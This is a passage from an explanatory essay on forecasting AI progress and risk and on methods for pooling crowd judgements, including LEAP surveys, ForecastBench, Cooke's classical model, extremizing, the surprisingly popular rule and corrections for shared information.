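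Forecasts also varied little between professions within the expert group. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in 32 of 408 comparisons in LEAP's early surveys, when chance alone would produce about 20. One profession's bias is therefore unlikely to drive the median, but these comparisons can't detect a bias that all the professions share.

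Another way to check forecasts is to look at how they change over time. If a group's forecasts rise in survey after survey, the group is probably reacting too slowly to news. Someone who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because she could make that revision now. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. A single rise like this is normal when there is news.

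Well-informed forecasters can be surprised too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed her 14 January forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. Seven weeks later, METR's estimate for the best model had risen from about five hours to about 12, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. Cotra works at METR, and many other forecasters defer to her, so her errors may spread. However, even a horizon above 40 hours at the end of the year would not prove that her forecast was poorly calibrated, because a calibrated forecaster should see results above her 80th percentile one time in five.

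Most of these errors concern tests that a computer can score, so they don't justify raising every forecast about AI. For real work, Naam finds an error in the opposite direction. Between June and October 2026, the length of research tasks that agents inside OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than implied by either the scenario *AI 2027*, which a small team of forecasters wrote, or an extrapolation of METR's chart. People can therefore underestimate how fast test scores rise and overestimate how much those scores mean in a workplace. Someone who asks whether the system in the video could replace a programmer needs to judge both correctly.

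### How the public does on ordinary questions

The public did poorly in the 2022 tournament, but lay crowds aren't necessarily bad at every kind of forecasting. ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters and with the public on hundreds of yes-or-no questions. Half are questions based on public data, such as whether expected inflation will rise or whether a swimmer will keep a world record, and the other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

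In 2024 the public's median forecast ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters' median and ahead of every language model. By October 2025 language models had pushed the public median down to 22nd place. The superforecasters were still first, with a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

The public lost some of those places to models that used another crowd's forecasts. On questions from forecasting sites and markets, ForecastBench gave some of the models the current crowd forecast. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts, and half were within half a percentage point of them. Bastani and colleagues point out that such copying scores well because the markets are accurate, but reveals little about the model's own ability.

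AI systems have improved further since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (summer 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, and that one of them ranks above it on the market questions. The institute last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

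Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that developers now know which kinds of data questions to expect and that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both points are reasonable. If the public forecasters were also rushed, their ranking understates how well a more careful lay crowd could forecast.

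The public's second place in 2024 suggests that the median forecast of laypeople can be quite good when the subject changes slowly and anyone can look up past figures. New AI abilities have no such history, and the tournament and LEAP suggest that people without one to consult tend to assume the future will resemble the present.

### Risks that nobody can score yet

These results don't directly show whose estimates of catastrophe to believe. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the tournament's first report in 2023, describes experts and superforecasters as two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity’s future". The experts have studied the dangers, and the superforecasters have accurately forecast other questions over short periods.

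In that first report, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 3%. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although they had months to debate and the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence that favours extinction by about 8 to 1, and the superforecasters evidently did not find the experts' arguments that strong.

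Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle which group's forecast was better either. Nobody could score the forecasts if humanity went extinct, and survival would be almost no evidence for the superforecasters' lower estimate of the risk. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%, a ratio of 1.03 to 1.

Researchers therefore hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show which long-term forecasters to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. More accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each long-term risk were close to zero and not statistically significant.

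The test rules out a strong link between skill and risk estimates, but it could have missed a weak one. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Scores on 38 questions also depend a good deal on luck. If luck accounts for half of the differences in score, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as only 0.14. The result also doesn't support the argument that superforecasters' records make their low risk estimates credible, or that experts' better results on AI tests make their high estimates credible.

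Some AI questions that resolve in 2030 will show more clearly which group is more accurate. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. But a forecaster who is right about when AGI arrives could still be wrong about whether it is dangerous.

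Lay estimates of such risks are especially sensitive to question wording because small probabilities are hard to express. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for a chance of one in some number, and listed the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Pooling the answers to either version would give a precise number that depended mostly on the wording.

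### When the panel decides the answer

The Bostrom question resolves on one person's opinion because people may never agree on a test for AGI. LEAP uses the opinion of its own panel instead. In the 2026 survey, it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that does two things:

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation
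- costs no more than five times as much as human labour

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Both dates assume that the agreement happens, so combining the experts' two medians gives about a 40% chance of a majority by 2050, rather than 50%.

This criterion makes a vague question scorable, so the organisers can reward accurate answers. A panellist who disagrees with his colleagues can also keep his own view and still predict correctly what they will say. But the probability that the panel announces AGI can differ from the probability that AGI exists. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will exist by a certain date. She expects a majority to recognise it 80% of the time if it exists, and to announce it mistakenly 15% of the time if it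 doesn't. Her forecast of the panel's verdict should then be 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 21.5%, more than twice the probability she gives to AGI itself.

The institute misreported an early result of this kind. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each, at the end of that year, as the best match for actual progress. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Critics pointed out the error in November 2025, and by early December the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

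The difference can be large. Suppose one forecaster thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, so her expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%, or 22%. A second forecaster is sure that 22% will choose "rapid" whatever happens, because he thinks some people always do. Both answer 22%, even though he may believe that rapid progress is impossible. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, which makes 22% the first forecaster's best answer. Under absolute error, her best answer would be 5%, because she thinks that share is 80% likely.

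Even after the report was corrected, it was unclear which question the participants had answered. At least one superforecaster later said that he had misread the question, and members of the public were probably no better at noticing the distinction. The answers also depended on the three scenarios on offer. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and someone who expected much less progress still had to treat "slow" as the best match.

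The 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities because forecasters directly estimate the chance of a majority. The result still depends on who is on the panel and how competent they are. The institute planned LEAP as a three-year project, so a later panel, with members not yet known, would have to decide the answer in 2050. If that panel shared a misconception about AI, the forecasters who predicted its mistake would receive the best scores.

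A survey could separate these matters by asking each person for her own probability of rapid progress, the probability that most of the panel will choose "rapid", and the share of the panel she expects to choose it if she turns out to be right. Most readers of such a survey want to know the first answer, though nobody may ever be able to score it.

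## Can calibration and weighting correct a crowd?

An organiser can measure a crowd's faults by mixing in a few *seed questions*, which are similar to the other questions but have known answers. The organiser can then try to correct those faults by giving more weight to raters who answer the seed questions well, adjusting the pooled answer, or training raters.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known weighting scheme, the *classical model*, in the late 1980s. An expert estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity, meaning she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the lowest estimate and a 5% chance of exceeding the highest. The three estimates create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values if her probabilities are accurate.

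Her *calibration score* is a p-value, as *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains. It is the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would miss those targets at least as badly by chance:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*))

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in each interval, *p* is the expected share, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The *informativeness score* rewards narrow ranges. If *r* is the share of the whole plausible range that an interval covers, then

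informativeness = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), averaged over the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

Suppose two viewers of the demonstration video also judge ten other AI systems, estimating how many of 100 test tasks each one completed. One viewer uses only the answers 20, 50 and 80, and the other uses only 40, 50 and 60.

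| Viewer's answers | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 50, 80 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 40, 50, 60 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.0021 |

The cautious viewer gets about 75 times as much weight, although both gave the same medians. The other viewer's narrow ranges can't make up for missing six of the ten true values. The weights therefore depend mostly on how well people know their own uncertainty, which is different from knowing a lot about AI.

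Luck also affects the weights. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any calibration score between 0 and 1, so one of two such experts will score at least three times as high as the other about a third of the time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seed questions are too few. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

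### How much do the weights help?

In one early comparison, Cooke's weights outscored equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison scored both sets of weights with Cooke's own formula, on the same seed questions that had determined his weights. The decision analyst Robert Clemen believed that the advantage disappeared on other questions, according to Cooke's (2008) reply to him.

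A real test would compare forecasts with the answers to the questions people cared about, but Colson and Cooke (2017) concede in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that this is rarely possible. Researchers instead use some of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) did this for 49 studies with 530 experts, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49, and their scores were 1.63 times as high on average (geometric mean).

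That score is still calibration multiplied by informativeness, and the whole gain came from informativeness. The average calibration score fell from 0.54 with equal weights to 0.43 with Cooke's. Cooke's weights made the pooled ranges narrower but somewhat less reliable, which is a questionable trade-off for someone preparing for a rare disaster.

Cooke and colleagues also compared the errors of single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as taking the median of their performance-weighted distributions. Most of this improvement came from combining the distributions, because averaging the medians also gave errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the equally weighted distributions. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, and they were tested on the same seed questions used to set them. For an organiser with little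 time, asking experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions equally is a better first step than weighting by performance.

The weights can also be unstable. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, seven experts received all the weight for some choices of seed questions and none for others.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and tested the pooled answers on 40 new questions. It measured error with a standard score for ranges rather than Cooke's own measure. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. When the researchers used the cut-off that worked best on the seed questions, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts and most of the gain disappeared.

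Gentle weighting therefore seems to help moderately, especially if some raters are bad. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) similarly found that, in panels of language models, majority votes and equally weighted averages were competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when the panel included unreliable ones.

### Weighting raters by what they add

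A rater can be accurate and still add nothing, because everyone else already says the same. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) therefore measure how much better or worse the crowd does without her. For yes-or-no questions, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, their formulas amount to

crowd's score = 100 − 100 × (outcome − mean forecast)²

rater's contribution = average of (crowd's score with her − crowd's score without her).

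Suppose three raters give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and it happens. Their mean is 0.6, which scores 84. Without the first rater, the mean would be 0.45 and the score 69.75, so her contribution is +14.25. The second rater contributes nothing, because the mean stays at 0.6 without him. The third contributes −9.75. After many questions, raters with a positive average contribution receive weights in proportion to it, and the others receive zero weight.

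Budescu and Chen tested this on 104 questions about current events, using 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten. They predicted each question with weights learned from the other questions. The squared error was 28% lower than with equal weights, whereas weighting people by their own past accuracy made it 39% higher. Budescu and Chen explain that almost everyone does well on some questions and badly on others, so a rater's record is a poor guide to whether she knows more than the crowd. With a logarithmic score instead of a quadratic one, the improvement over equal weights was only 7%.

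They then updated the weights as 90 later questions resolved. They report a 39% improvement, but their average scores rose from 83.56 to 87.90, which implies a 26% fall in squared error. The weighted crowd did better on 71 of the 90 questions, but on the 16 economic questions its squared error was about a third higher than with equal weights. In a later presentation, Chen notes that the method works best when the crowd has some expertise, from training or teamwork.

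### Averaging probabilities

Whatever the weights, the organiser still has to choose whether to average the probabilities or their log odds. The *log odds* of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%. For forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the log odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. Their average is 0.88, or a probability of about 0.71. The mean and median of the original forecasts are both 0.70, so the choice makes little difference here.

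The choice of averaging method matters when one rater is nearly certain. If two raters say 0.5 and a third says 0.99, the median is 0.5, the mean is 0.66 and averaging the log odds gives 0.82. If the third says 0.9999 instead, the log-odds result rises to 0.96. Giving her this much influence is sensible if she has decisive evidence, but not if she is habitually overconfident. A forecast of exactly 1 has infinite log odds, so the organiser must also decide how to replace it. The median is safer for a crowd whose confidence nobody has tested.

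### Making a pooled forecast more extreme

*Extremizing* pushes a pooled probability away from 0.5. The usual formula replaces *p* with

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*),

which multiplies its log odds by *a*. A factor of 1.5 takes the pooled forecast of 0.71 to about 0.79. Satopää (2014) describes a related method that uses logistic regression to extremize the average log odds.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this can help. First, errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale. If the best possible forecast is 0.99, a rater can be at most 0.01 too high but may be far too low, which lowers the mean but not the median. The second reason applies to both the mean and the median. Each rater has only part of the evidence and sensibly gives a less extreme forecast, but the group as a whole knows more than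 any member.

Suppose three viewers each give the AI system a different small programming job, as in the cascade example, and each job goes well. One good trial justifies a forecast of 70%, so every average of their forecasts is 70%. But three independent good trials together justify odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a forecast of about 93%, so the right factor is 3. If the three had watched the same trial, the right forecast would be 70% and the right factor would be 1.

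Baron and colleagues looked for the factors that would have worked best on 80 questions about international events, separately for people who rated their own expertise high and those who rated it low.

| Forecasts | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher expertise, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher expertise, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower expertise, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
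| Lower expertise, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The forecasts of less expert people needed more correction, presumably because these people knew how much they were missing. After correction, their forecasts scored better than those of more expert people. The gains are slightly overstated, because Baron and colleagues fitted the correction factors to the same questions they used to measure the gains. They have also seen cases where the best factor was below 1 because the forecasts were already too extreme.

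A bolder forecast has a larger error when it is wrong. For the question with the 0.71 forecast, extremizing raises the squared error from about 0.50 to 0.62 if the answer is no, but lowers it only from 0.09 to 0.04 if the answer is yes. Extremizing therefore reduces the average squared error only if events with such forecasts happen more than about 75% of the time, and checking whether they do requires resolved questions.

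The hundred viewers of the demonstration video all have the same evidence. As calculated earlier, a convincing video might justify a probability of 61% at most. If every viewer says 61%, the factor of 3.08 would raise that to 80%, even though no one has learned anything new.

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that extremizing should push an estimate away from the prior probability, the one people would give before seeing any evidence. Pushing away from 0.5 instead can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose only 10% of systems can finish a week-long project, and two viewers with separate favourable evidence each raise their estimate to 30%. Together, their evidence justifies 62%, but extremizing their average away from 0.5 by a factor of 1.5 would lower it to 22%.

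### What training changes

An organiser can also try to improve the raters. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, researchers randomly assigned some participants to a tutorial on probability. It advised them to consider how often similar events had happened, to average predictions from different sources, and to avoid errors such as overconfidence. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) reports that a month before the questions resolved, trained individuals had an average Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for untrained ones (lower is better).

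Their model separates three factors that affect accuracy. *Bias* is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. *Information* is the part of a forecaster's judgement that varies with the outcome, and *noise* is the part that varies for unrelated reasons. The table shows how much each contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
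|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals with untrained ones | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained teams with trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters with trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Training made people more consistent but not better informed. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the training helped people turn vague hunches into numbers, for example by showing that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 while 90% means only 9 to 1. The superforecasters were chosen for their past accuracy, so the last row doesn't show what an intervention would do for ordinary people.

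Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise. Training may therefore help a large crowd much less than it helps each member. On the model's scale, training reduced the variance of an individual's noise from 0.91 to 0.70. In the average of 100 people with independent noise, the variance would fall only from 0.009 to 0.007. Training reduced average bias, which pooling can't remove, only from 0.46 to 0.45. Working in teams reduced bias more, perhaps because the researchers had told team members to question one another's views.

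### Does skill carry over to questions nobody can check?

All these corrections assume that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions that matter. There is some evidence for this within a field. Cooke and colleagues shuffled each question's answers among the experts on a panel 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce only two or three such studies. Some experts are consistently better than others, though we can't tell from the seed questions whether they would also be better on other questions.

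Even closely related subjects can require different forecasting skills. Budescu and Chen studied professional forecasters of inflation and economic growth in Europe and found that 27% made a positive contribution on both subjects, 32% on neither and 41% on only one. If the two skills were unrelated and equally common, the expected shares would be about 23%, 28% and 50%, so success on one subject was only a weak sign of success on the other. In the tournament on existential risks, near-term accuracy likewise had no clear relation to estimates of long-run risk.

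A correction for bias can also fail when applied to a different subject. Individuals in the intelligence community's tournament, trained or not, overestimated the probability of changes in the status quo. The forecasters of AI test scores made the opposite mistake. Lowering every forecast of change, as the results on geopolitical questions would suggest, would have made the AI forecasts worse.

Selecting raters by their scores on seed questions helps little if skill on those questions transfers weakly to the real question. Suppose an organiser keeps the ten raters out of a hundred who score best on the seed questions, and luck accounts for half of the variation in scores. If true skill on the seed questions correlates at 0.8 with skill on the real question, the chosen ten will be about one standard deviation better than average on the real question. If the correlation is 0.2, they will be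 only about a quarter of a standard deviation better, and the organiser will have discarded the evidence from the other ninety.

The hardest questions to check may also differ from seed questions in the way that misleads people. If companies allow outside tests only of systems they are proud of, viewers can learn from those tests to trust demonstration videos, and then also trust videos of untested systems.

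### Choosing seed questions about AI

Good seed questions would put viewers in the same position as the real question about the video. The organiser could collect edited company videos of other AI systems that an outside laboratory has since tested on fresh projects, and ask viewers whether each system can do what its video suggests. General questions about computing would be easier to find, but they would measure what viewers know about computers, not whether an edited video can fool them. The set should include systems that failed the tests, and the results should be unpublished when viewers answer, so that neither they nor their chatbots can look them up.

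Such questions can reveal a shared error that can't be seen from the crowd's answers alone. Suppose the viewers' pooled forecasts for 20 videos average 70%, but only eight of the systems (40%) pass the test. The viewers' odds are 7 to 3 and the correct odds are 2 to 3, so the viewers' odds are 3.5 times too high. Dividing the odds by 3.5 would reduce a pooled forecast of 90% for the new video to 72%.

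But 20 videos don't measure the error precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the share of systems that pass runs from about 19% to 64%, so the right divisor could be anything from 1.3 to 10. Narrowing this range would take more videos, not more viewers. Selecting individual viewers is just as uncertain, since about six in a hundred people who guess at random would get at least 14 of the 20 answers right. Seed questions also may not be independent. Five products built on the same language model may succeed or fail together, and then videos of all five provide little more information than a video of one.

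The organiser can test part of the transfer assumption by choosing projects of different lengths. If weights learned on one-hour projects improve forecasts for four-hour projects, and weights learned on four-hour projects improve forecasts for 16-hour ones, it is more plausible that weighting will also help with a 40-hour week. If the advantage shrinks at each step, the organiser should return to equal weights for the longest projects. Questions about catastrophes have no comparable series of similar but smaller cases with known results. An organiser without suitable seed questions can only look at how the raters' answers relate to one another.

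### Corrections go out of date

Rapid progress limits how long the organiser can rely on a correction. On METR's curve, an AI system's odds of finishing a task are (*H*/*t*)^*b*, where *H* is the system's 50% time horizon and *t* is the time the task takes a human. If *b* is 1 and the best systems have a horizon of 10 hours in January, they have a 20% chance of finishing a 40-hour project. If the horizon then doubles every four months, it will reach 80 hours a year later, and the chance will rise to 67%.

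A viewer who always answers no would be right 80% of the time in the first January and 33% of the time in the next. Weights based on the first results would favour her just as she became one of the worst raters. Similarly, a correction for the whole crowd's excessive optimism could make its later judgements too pessimistic.

It helps to update the weights after each new result, as Budescu and Chen did. Some of their inflation forecasters began badly and improved, while others began well and got worse. But an organiser who discards old results has fewer left to learn from. With five new test results a month, a year provides 60 seed questions, but the systems in the oldest tests may be several doublings behind. The last four months provide only 20, which is too few to separate skill from luck with much confidence.

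## Can the truth be recovered from the raters' answers alone?

An organiser without seed questions can still find some clues about who is reliable in the raters' answers. A rater who agrees with nobody may be guessing, and one who expects to be outvoted may know something that others don't. Several methods use such clues in place of ground truth, but each assumes a relationship between the answers and the truth that the answers alone can't confirm.

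### Estimating answers and error rates together

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It needs raters who have each judged many of the same claims, and it has four steps:

1. Guess the answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater with those answers to estimate how often she is wrong about true claims and about false ones.
3. Recalculate the probability that each claim is true, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
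4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

If a rater is right with probability *a* on true and false claims alike, her vote gets a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). The weight is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% rater can outvote five 60% raters.

The procedure sounds circular, but agreement does reveal accuracy when errors are independent. Two raters with accuracies *a* and *b* agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

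2 × (share of claims on which they agree) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

Three raters give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of videos, Ann and Carla on 66%, and Ben and Carla on 62%. These figures fit accuracies of 90% for Ann, 80% for Ben and 70% for Carla. They also fit 10%, 20% and 30%, so the organiser has to assume that raters mostly do better than chance.

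*Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from yes-or-no votes to probabilities. The researchers asked 376 people online to judge 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, and collected 451,200 ratings. Their model learns how often each person uses each part of the probability scale for true and for false claims, so someone who says 95% whenever she is unsure loses influence.

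| Method | Approximate accuracy with many ratings per claim |
|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 62% |
| Majority vote | 70% |
| Average probability | 75% |
| Average log odds | 77% |
| Average log odds, after correcting each person with 600 known answers | 82% |
| Joint estimate of the answers and each person's habits, with no known answers | 83% |

The model did as well without known answers as a simpler method did with 600 of them, and it beat a version that used only yes-or-no votes. But it treats ratings as independent, so its probabilities were too extreme, and correcting them required claims with known answers. Each participant also rated all 1,200 claims, which few organisers could ask for. If each person gives only one rating, the model can't learn individual rating habits.

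### When a mistaken majority looks skilled

Suppose five people judge whether each of 20 AI systems is capable, and ten of the systems are. Three of the people are viewers who judge by how polished a system's video looks, and they say yes to the ten capable systems and six others. The other two are engineers who have seen the uncut recordings and are always right.

The majority vote matches the three viewers' answers and is right about 14 of the 20 systems. When the method compares each rater with the majority vote, the viewers agree with it on all 20 systems and the engineers on only 14.

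| Raters | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three viewers who judge by polish | 70% | 100% |
| Two engineers with the uncut recordings | 100% | 70% |

The next round gives the viewers even more weight, so no answer changes and the method stops. If it had started from the engineers' answers, it would have settled on those instead. The viewers' answers still give a better statistical fit, because they imply errors by two people rather than three.

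An organiser might become suspicious because the three viewers never disagree. Stinson and colleagues mention methods that allow for dependence between raters, but these need more data than many applications provide. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, criticise such models more broadly for looking for the consensus even where a minority has the best information.

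### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, look for that minority by also asking each rater how other people will answer. Their rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than the raters predicted. Of the hundred viewers of the demonstration video, 60% said "yes". If they had predicted on average that 75% would say "yes", the rule would choose "no" as the surprisingly popular answer, because it got 40% of the vote instead of the predicted 25%.

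To see why this might be right, suppose the viewers know how audiences react to such videos. If the system can finish a week-long project, 90% of an audience says yes. If it can't, the video is still impressive, but more people notice something wrong and only 60% say yes. The majority says yes in both cases, so a majority vote is useless here. The viewers don't know which case they are in, so each predicts something between the two figures. As *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out for the general case with two possibilities,

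yes votes if incapable < average prediction < yes votes if capable.

In a large audience, a share of yes votes below the average prediction therefore means that the system is incapable. Suppose viewers start with a 57% probability that it is capable. Those who notice nothing wrong raise this to 67% and predict that 80% of viewers will vote yes. Those who notice a problem lower it to 25% and predict that 67% will. If 60% of viewers notice nothing wrong and vote yes, the vote is below the average prediction of 75%.

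Prelec and colleagues use the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large historic city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. Almost everyone therefore predicts a large yes vote, and the actual yes vote is smaller than predicted.

Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and the rest say no with 83% confidence. The correct answer is no to the first and yes to the second. No rule that uses only votes and confidence can distinguish the two questions, but a rule that also uses predictions can, because the average predicted share of yes votes is 81% for the first and 42% for the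 second.

The rule finds the best answer that the crowd's evidence supports, which may still be wrong, as Prelec and colleagues acknowledge. If no viewer noticed that the editor had cut two hours of repairs, the audience would vote the same way whether or not the system was capable. The rule would then measure only how badly viewers predict one another's votes. Viewers who think others are more easily impressed than they are might predict that 75% will vote "capable" whenever 60% do, and the rule would reject every system.

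A minority can also know that it is a minority and be wrong. Before an American football game in 2017, 22% of a group of self-described experts picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the group had expected only 20% to pick them. The rule therefore chose the Browns, but the Steelers won.

### How well the rule has worked

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items and found 21.3% fewer errors than with a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for questions about US state capitals, like the Philadelphia example, but 14% for general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority. People who find the prediction too hard may well answer 50%, and viewers with no idea what others think of an AI system could do the same.

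Results have been weaker for forecasts of sports and elections. *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* (2018) reported that the rule outperformed every alternative tested. In a corrigendum, Lee, Danileiko and Vi found that a coding error had inflated the result. The rule predicted 170 of 256 games correctly, not 174, and did slightly worse than a majority vote of the same people.

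Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three further tests.

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | Statistical forecast by FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| 216 football games, students with the best quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
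| 110 US election races, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 110 US election races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| 110 US election races, best quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Among people who knew the subject, the rule did slightly better than the majority, but the gains amount to a few games or races and could be luck. Two of the gains also depended on a quiz with known answers to identify those people. Self-described expertise was a poor substitute for the quiz, though it would be the easiest thing to ask viewers of an AI video about. None of these tests concerned AI capabilities.

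### Correcting for shared information

Numerical estimates have a similar problem, because an average counts shared evidence once for every rater. Suppose the viewers estimate how many hours a programmer would need for part of the project. The true figure is 20, and estimates based only on the viewers' own experience would average 20. But every viewer has also heard the company say 40. If each gives equal weight to the company's figure and her own experience, their average estimate is 30, so the company's single claim counts for as much as the separate experience of a hundred people.

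Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each rater for her own estimate and for a guess at the average of everybody else's. Each viewer knows that the others have heard the company's figure, but she can't see their experience, so she uses her own estimate as her best guess of what it suggests. The guesses therefore average 35, halfway between the company's 40 and the average estimate of 30. The estimates are 5 hours below the guesses, which shows that private experience suggests a lower figure than the company's. The simplest correction, *minimal pivoting*, moves the average estimate another 5 hours away from the guesses, from 30 to 25.

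In this example the correction should be twice as large. If *w* is the weight that raters give to their private evidence, then in a large crowd

truth = average estimate + (average estimate − average guess)/*w*.

Since *w* is at most 1, moving by the plain difference is the smallest correction the formula allows. The organiser doesn't know *w*, so this is a cautious choice. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a larger correction.

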